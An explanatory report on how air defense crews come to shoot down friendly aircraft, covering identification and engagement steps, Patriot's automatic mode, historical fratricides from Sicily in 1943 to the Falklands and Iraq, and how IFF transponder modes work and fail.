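# How Air Defense Crews Come to Shoot Down Friendly Aircraft: Identification Failures and Automated Track Classification

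## How an air defense crew decides what to fire at

On 4 December 2026, a US Air Force F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz, where American forces were facing Iranian drones and missiles. The pilot ejected and survived. US Central Command's preliminary finding was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to Slayton (2026) in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*. Abraham (2026) reported in *Iran war* that an unnamed US official told the Associated Press that American forces had fired on the jet. The military has not yet published a full account.

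Friendly fire, or more formally fratricide, is fire by a force on its own or allied personnel or aircraft. Two days after the loss, the Pentagon's chief spokesperson, Sean Parnell, announced that the department would replace "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting" for cases where friendly units engage US or allied forces, saying there is nothing friendly about such fire, as Frank (2026) reported in *Pentagon Drops Term ‘Friendly Fire’ After US Fighter Jet Goes Down*. This report keeps the older terms because manuals and past investigations use them and because the new one is too broad. Read literally, "incorrect targeting" also covers a missile fired at a neutral airliner, which is not fratricide even if the crew made the same mistake.

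An air defense crew may be soldiers at a console beside a missile battery or sailors in a windowless room aboard a ship. They usually see a target only as a symbol on a screen, with a label attached by a computer, another unit or a member of the crew. They have to decide whether that label is reliable enough to justify firing. Fighter pilots face much the same decision, but they may be able to fly closer and look.

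### From radar echo to launch

The decision follows a fixed sequence: detect, track, classify, identify, apply the rules, fire and, if there is still time, abort. Detection means only that the radar has received an echo from something of possible military interest. After several echoes, the computer can build a track, which is a running estimate of one object's position, speed and heading. From then on, the crew has little information about the object beyond the track, so any error in it carries over into every later step. For example, two aircraft may appear under one symbol, or interference may produce a symbol where nothing is flying.

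Classification determines what kind of object a track represents, and identification determines whose it is. In the U.S. Army's (2020) manual on air and missile defense, the next steps are threat evaluation, in which the crew or its computer works out what the object is heading for and when it will arrive, and weapons assignment, which pairs the target with a launcher. Rules of engagement, the orders that govern when a crew may fire, determine whether the shot is allowed. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked on the US Army's Patriot missile system for more than 35 years, summarizes the early part of the cycle as "What is it? Whose is it?" and the next part as deciding whether the object is hostile and a valid target. Hawley adds that after launch, a Patriot operator can still abort the missile in flight.

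Crews must decide in time to stop an attacker before its weapon can hit the place they are defending. The Army uses "keep-out range" for the horizontal distance from that place at which a successful shot still protects it from the weapon. A jet flying at 250 meters a second covers 15 kilometers in a minute, while a short-range ballistic missile descending at 1,500 meters a second covers 90. Crews therefore have minutes to decide about some aircraft and well under a minute for some missiles. Following the manual's advice to engage as far forward as possible leaves them even less time.

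### What it is and whose it is

Official vocabulary does not clearly separate classification from identification. The U.S. Army treats classification as a task within identification and counts nationality among the features it establishes. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), the doctrine common to all the U.S. services, "classification" can also mean the friend-or-hostile label assigned at the end. It is useful to separate the question of what an object is from the question of who owns it, because they rest on different evidence. Speed, altitude, trajectory and radar signature help establish what an object is, but they are much less useful for establishing who owns it, since opposing air forces sometimes fly the same type of aircraft and the Joint Chiefs warn that small friendly drones may be identical to the enemy's.

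A crew that is wrong about what an object is may never ask whether it is friendly. Suppose software classifies a friendly jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar emissions and so threatens the battery itself. Nobody expects a missile to answer a radio challenge or keep to a safe corridor, so a missing reply, a wrong route and a course straight for the radar, which would be puzzling in a friendly aircraft, all fit the classification. The rules for self-defense then apply, and the crew has less time to doubt the classification. A Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003 after this misclassification, and Hawley notes that the rules at the time permitted the shot.

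A missile isn't always an enemy's, because friendly forces launch missiles through the same airspace. But a missile descending on the crew's own position nearly always is, so when a track that appears to be doing this is wrongly labeled a missile, the crew will find it hard to resist assuming it is hostile.

### Evidence of ownership

Military doctrine divides aircraft identification methods into positive and procedural. Positive identification relies on an aircraft's signals, physical features or point of origin. The best-known method is identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio challenge that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer with a valid code. Many aircraft also report their position over a data link, which a crew can match to a track. Some sensors can recognize an aircraft type from its physical signature without the pilot's cooperation. An observer can also identify an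 aircraft by sight if it is close enough, the light is good enough and the observer knows what different aircraft look like.

Procedural identification depends on an aircraft's behavior. Planners publish routes, altitudes, times and maneuvers for friendly aircraft, and crews presume that any aircraft following them is friendly. Under Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine, a crew may assume that an aircraft is hostile if it breaks the rules and nobody has positively identified it otherwise. A pilot with battle damage, a dead radio or an outdated route card can therefore look like an attacker. Under the same doctrine, planners should write special procedures for bringing home aircraft that cannot identify themselves, which suggests that this problem is common in war.

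A crew can also rely on another unit's identification. A ground controller or radar aircraft may already have spoken to the pilot, and an authenticated voice report of position, matched to a radar contact, counts as positive identification. This works only if both units mean the same track. Formation assessment extends the identity of one aircraft to others that appear to be flying with it. The Joint Chiefs call this "guilt by association" and point out that it can lead a crew to classify a friendly aircraft as hostile because it strayed near an enemy formation, or an enemy aircraft as friendly because it is flying close behind a friendly formation.

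Some systems, including Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, can combine evidence about an aircraft and assign it an identity automatically. This reduces the crew's work when many aircraft are in the air, but according to the Joint Chiefs, it can also lead to mistaken identities, friendly fire and accidental protection of the enemy.

These methods do not have to identify an object with certainty. US doctrine defines combat identification as a characterization of an object accurate enough "to support an engagement decision", so the accuracy required depends on the decision. The April 2023 edition of the joint doctrine changed only "attaining" to "achieving" in that definition, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*.

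### From a label to permission to fire

A track is usually classified as friendly, neutral, hostile or unknown. It is unknown when there is too little evidence to identify it, and hostile when someone with the authority to do so declares it hostile under criteria the commander has approved for that phase of the campaign. A crew under stress can confuse the two. The weapons control status in force determines whether the crew may treat them differently. Under "weapons free", it may fire at any track it has not identified as friendly, including unknown ones. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at tracks identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", it may fire only in self-defense or on a direct order. A change in status can therefore make an aircraft that fails to identify itself a target, even if the aircraft does nothing differently.

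A hostile label does not by itself permit a crew to fire. The Joint Chiefs of Staff separate the authority to identify a track, the authority to commit, and the authority to engage. Commit authority lets a unit prepare (send a fighter to intercept, have a battery track the target). The joint force commander holds engagement authority and normally delegates it to the area air defense commander, who may delegate it further down. In ordinary area defense, a battery must therefore hold engagement authority or request it before firing. Patriot units work under the operational control of the Air Force, and Hawley reported in 2017 that the Air Force kept engagement authority for every Patriot shot.

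Firing in self-defense is quicker because the crew doesn't have to request permission. Under US rules, a unit commander always has the right and the obligation to defend the unit and other US forces nearby against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A crew judges hostile intent from what an object is doing, so it can also decide to fire before it has established whose the object is. This is the right arrangement for a real missile thirty seconds away, but when the object is a mislabeled friendly aircraft, skipping the request removes the step at which a second headquarters might have recognized it.

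### Patriot's two modes

These choices are unusually easy to see in Patriot, which the US Army first fielded in 1984, because its designers built them in as switches. In semi-automatic mode, the system recommends a shot and an operator must authorize it. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it, so a distracted or undecided crew, which is most likely to do nothing, will let the shot go ahead. A separate setting lets the operator handle identification manually or leave it to the computer.

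A crew can intervene at several points. It can query the system about a track and compare the label with outside information. It can withhold authorization in semi-automatic mode or halt the engagement in automatic mode. It can also keep the launchers on standby, which leaves automatic mode with nothing to fire, or abort a missile in flight. Hawley nevertheless considers automatic mode close to all-or-nothing, with few points at which operators can influence the engagement logic while it runs.

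Patriot's history explains some of this. One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear warheads at the edge of space. No friendly aircraft fly that high, so once Safeguard had identified an object as an incoming warhead, there was little need to check whether it was friendly. Patriot needs that check because it operates at lower altitudes, among airliners, returning fighters and drones. The Army's first guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot had to engage Iraqi Scuds, a type of tactical ballistic missile, too quickly for a person to manage each step.

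Semi-automatic mode may offer less protection than its definition suggests. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of 28 air defense systems, argue that at machine speed the requirement for human approval can become a time-limited veto in practice. An operator with ten seconds and one source of information formally makes the decision but has little basis for it. The extent of this problem depends on the target. When a slow aircraft is still at long range, semi-automatic mode leaves time for a radio call, so the modes do differ in practice.

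### Two ways to be wrong

An air defense crew can err by shooting down a friendly aircraft or by holding fire and letting an attacker through (called a "leaker"). With the evidence and the time fixed, any rule that makes one error rarer makes the other more common. If a crew waits for firmer identification before firing, it will shoot down fewer friendly aircraft, but some attackers will arrive before it has identified them.

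If a shot always hits and waiting would bring no new information, firing at a track does less expected harm than holding fire when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, where *p* is the probability that the track is an attacker, *L* is the harm if an attacker gets through and *F* is the harm of shooting down a friend. This is true when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *L*). If the two harms are equal, the crew should fire at anything more likely than not to be an attacker. If letting an attacker through would do 99 times as much harm as shooting down a friend, the threshold falls to one percent. The Joint Chiefs of Staff likewise say that under a mass attack by aircraft and cruise missiles that may carry weapons of mass destruction, a commander may have to accept weaker identification and more friendly fire.

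The ratio of friendly to hostile aircraft matters as much as the stakes. Suppose 1,000 friendly aircraft and 10 attackers cross a battery's airspace, and the battery's procedure flags 99 percent of the attackers and wrongly flags one percent of the friendly aircraft. It will flag about ten of each, so about half its targets will be friendly despite the low error rate, because friendly aircraft outnumber attackers 100 to one. By Hawley's count, two of 11 Patriot engagements in the 2003 invasion of Iraq were fratricides.

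Better sensors or more time can reduce both errors at once, but orders issued during a war seldom provide either. After Patriot's second fratricide of 2003, the Air Force barred the batteries from engaging, even in self-defense, unless its own controllers approved the particular shot. This restriction was hard to reconcile with doctrine, which describes the right of self-defense as permanent. Ballistic missiles often arrive before such approval can, so Hawley judged that the restriction effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Patriot did not fire again in that campaign, but Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles, so the restriction let none through.

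## Air defense fratricide before automated classification, 1943 to 1982

During the Second World War, most gunners identified aircraft by eye, helped by a warning order if one had reached them. In February 1943, as American troops fell back from the Kasserine Pass in Tunisia, their antiaircraft guns damaged five American planes beyond repair on one day and shot up five P-38 fighters on the next. The P-38 had a distinctive double fuselage, and the gunners had been told to expect friendly aircraft flying low. Shrader (1982), in *Amicicide*, a US Army survey of friendly fire, therefore rules out mistaken identity and blames poor training and fire discipline among nervous troops in retreat. However, a distinctive shape helps only if the gunner looks for it before firing, so mistaken identity and poor discipline are hard to separate. The local air commander then forbade ground troops to fire on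 any aircraft until it had attacked them, which protected friendly pilots but let enemy aircraft attack first.

### The night of 11 July 1943

A much larger disaster followed five months later in Sicily, where American and British forces had landed on 10 July. The next morning George Patton, commanding the US Seventh Army, ordered about 2,000 paratroopers of the 504th Regimental Combat Team to fly from Tunisia that evening and drop behind American lines near Gela. They flew in 144 slow, unarmed C-47 transports. The US Army's official history of the campaign covers the incident in its chapter *Airborne Reinforcement*.

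Matthew Ridgway, who commanded the paratroopers' division, had worried for weeks about sending a second wave over an invasion fleet. In June the naval representatives refused to promise a safe corridor, and Ridgway recommended against any drops after the first day without one. On 7 July the Navy agreed to hold its fire if the transports kept to set routes and flew the last leg over land. The planners therefore routed them across the coast 30 miles east of Gela and then along a corridor two miles wide, at 1,000 feet, over friendly troops all the way.

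At 8:45 on the morning of the drop, Patton told the principal commanders to warn their units, especially the antiaircraft battalions. Ridgway checked six gun crews that afternoon and found that five had received the warning. An officer promised to raise the subject at a meeting later that day. Even crews that had received the warning may have been misled, because it gave the time of the drop as about 11:30 p.m. and the first paratroopers jumped at 10:40.

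By then the gunners had been under attack since dawn. The German and Italian air forces sent 481 aircraft against the beachheads that day. In the afternoon a bomb set off the ammunition aboard the *Robert Rowan*, and later bombers used the smoking wreck as a beacon. The heaviest raid began at about 9:50 p.m., and for roughly an hour friendly and enemy aircraft were mixed over Gela among the shell bursts. The bombers left just before the transports reached the coast.

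The leading flight dropped its paratroopers without incident. The second was within sight of its last checkpoint when a single machine gun opened fire. Nobody has established whether the gun was on shore or on a ship. Within minutes, every Allied gun in the beachhead and the fleet seemed to be firing, and each group of transports appears to have met heavier fire than the one before. Formations broke up, and eight pilots turned back to Africa with their paratroopers still aboard. Others dropped them wherever they could, some into the sea. The destroyer *Beatty* fired for five seconds on a transport that had already crash-landed in the water. When the regiment's commander, Reuben Tucker, landed, he had to stop five American tank crews from firing machine guns at the aircraft overhead. Another group of paratroopers shouted the password to the Americans firing at them and drew heavier fire, apparently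 because different units had different passwords.

Counts of the losses differ. The official history's count is the best documented because its paratrooper figures (81 dead, 132 wounded and 16 missing) come from Ridgway's casualty report. It also lists 23 of the 144 aircraft as lost and 37 as badly damaged. Shrader adds 90 aircrew casualties, for a total of 319. A U.S. Army web page gives 33 aircraft and more than 300 paratroopers, and the second number looks like Shrader's total with the aircrews counted as paratroopers.

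Sources disagree on how many of the 23 aircraft friendly guns shot down. Shrader counts all 23, but an enemy machine gun brought down at least one. *Conquest of Sicily*, a chapter of the Army Air Forces' official history, attributes perhaps 25 losses to friendly fire across all the large airborne operations on the island, 11 of them two nights later. That would leave only about 14 for 11 July.

### Why one gun set off the rest

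The senior commanders disagreed about the cause. Paul Williams, whose command flew the transports, blamed poor coordination between the services or a failure to pass instructions down. Carl Spaatz, Williams's superior, thought the greatest mistake was that nobody had placed definite restrictions on the guns while the column passed. *Conquest of Sicily* blames haste, which left too little time to warn the ships. It also states that the enemy had retaken the drop zone, which is hard to reconcile with the account in *Airborne Reinforcement* that Ridgway was standing there waiting for the paratroopers.

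Admiral Andrew Cunningham, the Allied naval commander, defended the gunners. He wrote that at night ships fire at once on any aircraft that approaches them, particularly a low one, because otherwise too many ships would be lost. He therefore blamed the route or the navigation. By his account, the fleet was under what doctrine now calls weapons free, and the transports were safe only if every gun crew had been told not to fire on them. Cunningham did not explain why crews failed to recognize C-47s flying very low and continuously flashing amber recognition lights from their bellies.

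Air Chief Marshal Arthur Tedder doubted that anyone could have warned all the troops and ships in time, and thought a single mistaken shot could have set off the firing anyway: "AA firing at night is infectious and control almost impossible." His explanation fits the sequence of events better than the others do. A gunner who cannot tell what is overhead has reason to treat a neighbor's fire as a sign that the neighbor has identified an enemy. When hundreds of gunners reason this way, they appear to confirm one another, although the whole barrage may have started with one person's guess.

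Training may have kept at least one ship from firing on the transports. The destroyer *Jeffers* held its fire, and the naval historian Samuel Eliot Morison credited its gun crews' intensive practice in recognizing aircraft. *Airborne Reinforcement* repeats this with some caution and adds that few other ships held their fire.

A board of inquiry reached only general conclusions, and some units denied that they had ever received a warning. Ridgway judged that responsibility was too divided for punishment to be fair or useful. On 13 July, before anyone could act on the lessons, 124 aircraft carried British airborne troops to a bridge farther up the coast, through a corridor that again nobody had properly cleared. By *Conquest of Sicily*'s count, friendly fire destroyed 11 of the aircraft and damaged 50.

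### Corridors, silent guns and painted stripes

The reviews that followed recommended giving ground and naval forces at least 12 hours' notice of an airborne operation and keeping ships, as far as possible, about five miles clear of the route on either side. Such a corridor lets gunners identify aircraft by position instead of appearance, which they can do in the dark. It works only if the pilots can stay inside it and the gunners know where and when it applies. On the first night of the Sicily landings, high winds pushed many transports off their route before they reached Malta.

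A simpler safeguard is to order the guns to hold fire, so that crews do not have to identify aircraft. In September 1943, when paratroopers were due to reinforce the beachhead at Salerno on the Italian mainland, the American commander there, Mark Clark, ordered every antiaircraft gun in the area to hold fire from 9 p.m. until further notice. He also sent officers to the batteries to make sure the crews had received and understood the order. The drop succeeded. While such an order is in force, however, the guns offer no protection against a real raid, so a commander can use it only for a short and definite period.

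Neither method suited the Normandy landings of June 1944, when thousands of Allied aircraft would pass over the fleet day after day. Friendly aircraft already carried IFF, but according to Wikipedia's *Invasion stripes*, a study concluded that so many aircraft would saturate the system. On 17 May the Allied air commander, Trafford Leigh-Mallory, approved a painted substitute of five alternating white and black bands around each wing and the rear fuselage. Each band was 18 to 24 inches wide so that gunners could see the pattern easily, according to Stars and Stripes. Ground crews painted the aircraft in a hurry on the night of 5 June, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *OPERATION OVERLORD*.

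The stripes let a gunner recognize a friendly aircraft without having to identify its type. Four-engine heavy bombers went without them because the Germans flew so few that any such bomber was probably Allied, according to HistoryNet. The stripes were visible only in daylight and at short range, so they would have done little to protect the transports over Gela. They also made aircraft parked at forward airfields easier for the enemy to spot, and a month after the landings the Allies ordered them removed from the upper surfaces. By the end of 1944, when the German air force was nearly absent over France, the stripes were gone entirely, according to Wikipedia.

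### The uncertain losses of 1973

Guided missiles extended the range at which a crew could make the same mistake. The Arab-Israeli war of October 1973 is often cited as the extreme case, but there is little evidence for the claim that Egypt's air defenses destroyed more Egyptian aircraft than Israeli ones. An unsigned article on Weapons and Warfare estimates that they destroyed 45 to 60 Egyptian aircraft. *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (CIA, 1975) divides 515 Arab aircraft losses by cause and has no entry for fire from their own side. It lists 59 losses as unexplained, but these are spread over all the Arab air forces, so 60 Egyptian losses would be possible only if Egyptian weapons had shot down some of the aircraft credited to the Israelis. The CIA also counted 51 Israeli aircraft lost on the Egyptian front, which falls within the 45 to 60 range, so even an accurate estimate would not show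 that Egypt's air defenses destroyed more Egyptian aircraft than Israeli ones.

### HMS *Cardiff* and the Gazelle

A case from the Falklands War of 1982 is much better documented. On the night of 6 June, under a clear sky and a bright moon, a British Army Gazelle helicopter left the headquarters of 5 Infantry Brigade at Darwin, on East Falkland, for a hilltop 19 nautical miles away. Soldiers had set up a radio relay station there the day before, but the link was not working properly, so the Gazelle was bringing spare parts, a signals officer and a technician. A missile destroyed the helicopter on the way, killing both passengers and the two crew.

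Offshore, the destroyer HMS *Cardiff* was shelling Argentine positions in support of a different brigade. Its crew also had orders to stop Argentine aircraft from using the airfield at Port Stanley, and three nights earlier they had engaged one that was trying to use it. A defense minister, John Stanley, summarized the board of inquiry's findings in Parliament (Hansard, 1987). The board found that the radar showed a contact over East Falkland heading toward the airfield along a route that Argentine aircraft had used before. Nobody had forecast any friendly flights, and the contact sent no IFF reply or other friendly signal. The crew judged it to be Argentine and probably fixed-wing, which met the approved criteria for firing, and launched Sea Dart missiles.

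*Cardiff*'s crew misidentified both the aircraft's type and its side, although each piece of evidence they used was accurate. The Gazelle gave no IFF reply because its set was off. British forces had found that the set interfered with other weapon systems they considered critical to the battle. The helicopter's destination, a relay station, would have explained its route, but nobody had told the ship about the station. Standing procedures did not require the brigade to tell *Cardiff* about the flight, because the helicopter was on a brigade task in the brigade's own airspace. However, the zone in which the ship could fire its missiles covered much of the same island. The board found that neither the Army nor the Navy staffs had understood in time what that overlap meant. It blamed an accumulation of errors at all levels and recommended no action against any individual.

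The government took four years to acknowledge the probable cause. According to Stanley's earlier statement in Hansard (1986), commanders suspected on the day of the loss that *Cardiff*'s missile had hit the helicopter, but they could not rule out Argentine troops, held no inquiry and reported it lost in action. They decided not to add to the families' grief with an unproven suspicion. The official despatch in The London Gazette (1982) listed the Gazelle among the campaign's losses without giving a cause. That same month, the Army Air Corps told a coroner that a type of missile used by the enemy had destroyed it, based on laboratory tests of fragments from the wreckage. At some point, searchers found a Sea Dart casing several hundred yards away.

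In November 1985 a review concluded that those tests could not establish where the fragments came from. The Ministry of Defence then accepted that *Cardiff* was probably responsible and told the relatives on 23 May 1986. The Los Angeles Times' *Friendly Fire Apparently Downed British Copter* reported the ministry's first public explanation, which was that a warning from a central control unit had failed to reach the ship. The board, which the government convened only after further questions in Parliament, found no evidence that anyone outside the brigade had known about the flight, so probably no warning was sent.

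### Causes that needed no software

Official tallies probably miss cases like this one, which was recorded as a combat loss for four years. Shrader found only 15 incidents of ground or naval gunners firing on friendly aircraft, all but one from the Second World War, and thought the true number was much higher. Shrader attributed seven to poor training and fire discipline, five to poor coordination and three to misidentification. None involved a mechanical malfunction. The proportions are not very informative because the categories overlap. With better coordination, for example, *Cardiff*'s crew would have known whose helicopter they were looking at.

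Sicily and the Falklands shared a cause: the crews who fired did not know the friendly aircraft's flight plan. In Sicily a plan existed but the warning did not reach some of the guns, while in the Falklands the procedures did not require a warning. In both cases, a recent attack had also primed the crews to expect another. The same thing happened off New Britain in the Pacific on 26 December 1943, when Japanese dive bombers flew through a formation of American B-25s and Allied gunners shot down two of the B-25s along with one of the attackers. Fratricide does not require panic, however. Aboard *Cardiff*, one crew applied its rules to one contact, and contagious firing played no part.

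The friendly aircraft also did not identify themselves in a way that air defense crews could use. Over Gela, the transports flashed their recognition lights, but the gunners either missed or ignored them. The Gazelle had an identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder, but British forces had a sound reason for leaving it off.

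## How identification friend or foe works and how it fails

British forces had switched off the Gazelle's transponder, but a friendly aircraft may give no valid reply to an IFF challenge for many other reasons. The exchange takes a fraction of a second and works only if the equipment at both ends is running, the codes match and nothing blocks or drowns out the signals. Whatever causes a failure, the air defense crew usually sees a track with no reply beside it, and the pilot may get no warning.

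### One challenge and one reply

An interrogator, usually linked to a search radar, sends a challenge on 1,030 megahertz in a beam from a rotating antenna. In the older unencrypted modes, the challenge contains two pulses, each less than a microsecond long, and the gap between them specifies the information requested. For example, a gap of 3 microseconds requests a Mode 1 code, and a gap of 21 microseconds requests the aircraft's altitude. Because the antenna also leaks energy to the sides, the interrogator sends a comparison pulse in all directions. The aircraft's transponder replies only if the beam's pulses are clearly stronger than the comparison pulse, which means that the antenna is pointing at the aircraft. Without this check, a nearby aircraft would appear on several bearings at once, according to *Identification Equipment*, a US Navy training chapter on the Mark XII system, which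 uses Modes 1 to 4.

The transponder replies in all directions on 1,090 megahertz. An unencrypted reply begins and ends with a marker pulse, and the pattern of pulses between them forms a code. The reply doesn't indicate its mode, so the interrogator must treat it as a reply to the challenge just sent.

In Mode 4, the older encrypted form, the aircraft and the interrogator each check the other's signal. The challenge starts with four synchronizing pulses, followed by up to 32 pulses of encrypted information. A cryptographic computer in the aircraft tests the challenge against a secret key loaded beforehand by the crew or ground staff. If the challenge is valid, the transponder replies with three pulses whose timing depends on the challenge, and the interrogator uses the same key to check that timing. The transponder does not reply to an invalid challenge, which makes it harder for an enemy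 to trick the aircraft into revealing its position.

The interrogator then has to match the reply to a radar track. It uses the direction of its beam and the delay between challenge and reply to locate the aircraft. Radio waves travel 300 meters in a microsecond, so the round trip to an aircraft 150 kilometers away takes about a thousandth of a second. On the Navy's older screens, a valid Mode 4 reply appeared as a single slash just beyond the radar echo. Newer systems attach the result to the track as a symbol or label.

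A slowly rotating search radar may collect 30 to 40 replies from one transponder each time the beam passes, which protects against chance failures. If each challenge had an independent 50 percent chance of failing, 30 in a row would fail about once in a billion passes. But a transponder without power won't answer any challenge, however many the radar sends. The Navy used Mode 4 more sparingly because continuous challenges interfered with the other modes and raised security concerns. Its operators were supposed to challenge a presumed enemy at least twice, on detection and again before firing.

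### What each mode establishes

| Mode | Main users | Content of the reply | Encrypted? | What a valid reply establishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Military | One of 32 codes, usually for the mission | No | The transponder is using that code |
| 2 | Military | One of 4,096 codes, for a particular aircraft or ship | No | The transponder is using that code |
| 3/A | Military and civil | One of 4,096 codes, which air traffic control normally assigns | No | The transponder is using that code |
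| C | Military and civil | Altitude in 100-foot steps | No | The altitude that the aircraft is reporting |
| S | Mainly civil | A 24-bit address for the individual aircraft, often with other data | No | The transponder is using that address |
| 4 | Military | Three pulses with encrypted timing | Yes | The transponder has the current key |
| 5 | Military | Encrypted identity data and, at Level 2, position | Yes | The transponder has the current key |

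Anyone with a suitable receiver can record an unencrypted code and copy it. These codes are useful to a crew that has other information, such as a list of the day's missions, but they are weak evidence of whose aircraft it is. An encrypted reply is much stronger evidence, though it identifies the equipment and not the person flying the aircraft. An enemy who captured a working transponder with a current key could use it, so military transponders have a switch that erases the key.

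No mode has a reply that means "foe". Enemy aircraft have no reason to announce themselves, and neither they nor airliners have the key for a valid Mode 4 or Mode 5 reply. Mode 4 can confirm a friend, but it leaves every other aircraft unidentified, including a friend with a broken transponder. RF Cafe's *IFF Identification Friend or Foe*, a copy of a radar handbook, is therefore only half right when it describes Mode 4 as "the only true method of determining friend or foe". Even so, according to *Identification Equipment*, operators class an aircraft that does not respond as either "unknown" or "hostile".

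### Failures aboard the aircraft

A transponder can lose power without the crew noticing. In 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado whose crew had checked their IFF switches. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) concludes that the transponder probably had a type of power failure that the cockpit might not display. The commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF check with a controller after takeoff and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every type of failure.

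An expired key is also hard to notice. Mark XII transponders have a caution light that comes on when the transponder fails to answer a valid Mode 4 challenge. However, the light stays off if someone has loaded the wrong day's key or selected the wrong one of the two stored keys. This is probably because a computer with the wrong key rejects a genuine challenge as invalid, and transponders normally do not answer invalid challenges.

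The light does come on if the transponder is in standby or has no key, but only after somebody has challenged the aircraft, and by then the challenger may be preparing to fire.

In a steep turn, the wing or fuselage can block signals between the transponder's antenna and the interrogator. The pilot and the air defense crew may not notice, but the aircraft should reply again once it levels out. Newer transponders reduce the problem by using two antennas, one on top of the aircraft and one underneath.

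### Failures in transmission

Aircraft flying close together can garble one another's replies. An unencrypted reply lasts about 20 microseconds, in which time a radio signal travels six kilometers. Because the signals travel out and back, replies from two aircraft in the same beam overlap when their distances from the interrogator differ by less than about three kilometers. Fighters often fly closer together than that. Mark XII decoders blank the code readout when replies overlap. An attentive operator can see the overlapping pulses on the raw display and, given time, may be able to separate them by enlarging that part of the picture.

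An interrogator also picks up replies that other interrogators triggered, which operators call "fruit". A filter removes most of them because they are not synchronized with the interrogator's own challenges. A transponder cannot answer two interrogators at once, so some challenges may go unanswered in heavy traffic. Allied planners feared this kind of saturation over Normandy in 1944. A busy transponder looks the same as a broken one to the challenging crew, although the busy one should answer a later challenge.

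An air defense crew may or may not notice jamming, depending on its frequency. Noise on 1,090 megahertz reaches the interrogator, where operators may see it on the screen or get a warning light. Noise on 1,030 megahertz can prevent a distant aircraft from receiving the challenge while the interrogator appears to work normally.

### Failures at the interrogator

Crews can lack the codes they need. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado had a working Mode 4 interrogator but had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft were using. The Ministry of Defence thought poor communications might have made it hard for the battery to get the codes, so the crew may have known it lacked them.

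If an interrogator has the wrong Mode 4 key, every friendly aircraft rejects its challenges. A crew would soon suspect its own equipment if 20 friendly aircraft on the screen failed to reply, but if there were only one, the crew would have no others to compare it with.

Interrogators have alarms for some faults. The Navy's shipboard set warns the operator if the key has been erased or the cryptographic computer has malfunctioned. Operators can override some alarms. *Interrogator Functional Description*, a Navy manual page on an aircraft-mounted set, lists a switch for overriding the Mode 4 alarm.

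Console settings can hide replies without triggering an alarm. A ship's console displays only the modes selected on its own panel, even if the interrogator is challenging aircraft in others. When one operator challenges aircraft in Mode 4, other consoles using the same interrogator temporarily lose replies in every other mode. If the decoder loses power, a bypass keeps the radar echoes on the screen, so the radar picture looks normal but contains no replies. An operator would probably notice if many aircraft stopped replying at once.

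The display can also show an old reply. Code readouts on the Navy's older equipment stay lit for an adjustable time after the beam has passed, normally a little less than one rotation of the antenna. If the setting is too long, an operator may see the code of an aircraft that has stopped replying or moved away, and may not realize that the code is out of date. Newer IFF equipment can also have faults, as it did on the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* when the ship fired on two friendly Super Hornets in December 2024.

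### A valid reply on the wrong track

Replies in Modes 1 to 4 do not contain the aircraft's position, so the interrogator has to estimate it from the beam's direction and the reply's delay. A beam three degrees wide is about five kilometers across at a range of 100 kilometers, which is wide enough to contain both a friendly aircraft and an enemy one. According to *Identification Equipment*, an operator who selects several aircraft at once while requesting several modes also cannot tell which code belongs to which aircraft.

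If the system attaches a friend's reply to an enemy's track, it protects the enemy and makes the friend appear not to have replied. The crew is unlikely to notice because both symbols look normal. The mistake may also persist, since Navy operators did not need to challenge a confirmed friend again in Mode 4 unless the track had broken. This rule kept transmissions to a minimum, but if the computer moved a track from one aircraft to another without showing a break, the friendly label would move with it.

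### Mode 4 in Iraq

Coalition forces relied on Mode 4 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, concluded that Mode 4 "performed very poorly". The members were not surprised, because many training exercises had already shown the same weakness, but they were puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support for a robust fix.

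The full report is classified, and the public summary gives no failure rate. The summary also does not distinguish broken equipment from missing keys or poor procedures, which need different remedies. The verdict is therefore good evidence that Mode 4 was unreliable in service, but not that its basic design was at fault.

The Defense Science Board task force also pointed to the scale of the campaign. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in an area with about 60 Patriot fire units. The task force estimated that there could have been millions of observations, and there would have been about 2.5 million if every unit had observed every flight. With so many, even a very rare failure could lead to fratricide. For example, if only one flight in 1,000 had a broken transponder, 41 flights would have been unable to reply. The task force therefore recommended repairs to Mode 4 and protections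 that did not depend on IFF, such as safe return corridors.

### What Mode 5 changes

Mode 5 uses a new signal and newer cryptography. Its codes depend on the time of day, so an enemy cannot simply record a reply and use it later, but the interrogator and transponder both need accurate clocks and the right key. During development, officials judged the basic reply vulnerable to spoofing. This delayed certification of the cryptographic computers, and the US National Security Agency and NATO had to approve a fix.

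Several Mode 5 features address specific Mode 4 failures. *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, part of the fiscal 2014 annual report from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), describes two of them. Each transponder waits for a random interval before replying, which keeps the replies of closely spaced aircraft from overlapping. Mode 5 also has a "lethal interrogation", a last challenge that a crew sends just before firing. A transponder should answer it even in standby, so a pilot who has left the switch in the wrong position gets another chance to be identified as friendly.

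At Level 2, Mode 5 also lets an aircraft report its own position in encrypted form. The air defense system can compare this position with the radar track instead of relying only on the beam's direction and the reply's delay, so it is less likely to attach a reply to the wrong aircraft. Shephard Media's *BAE Systems IFF is certified for F-22* reports that the F-22 fighter's transponder complies with the Level 2 standard. The reported position is only as accurate as the aircraft's navigation, which jamming of satellite signals can degrade.

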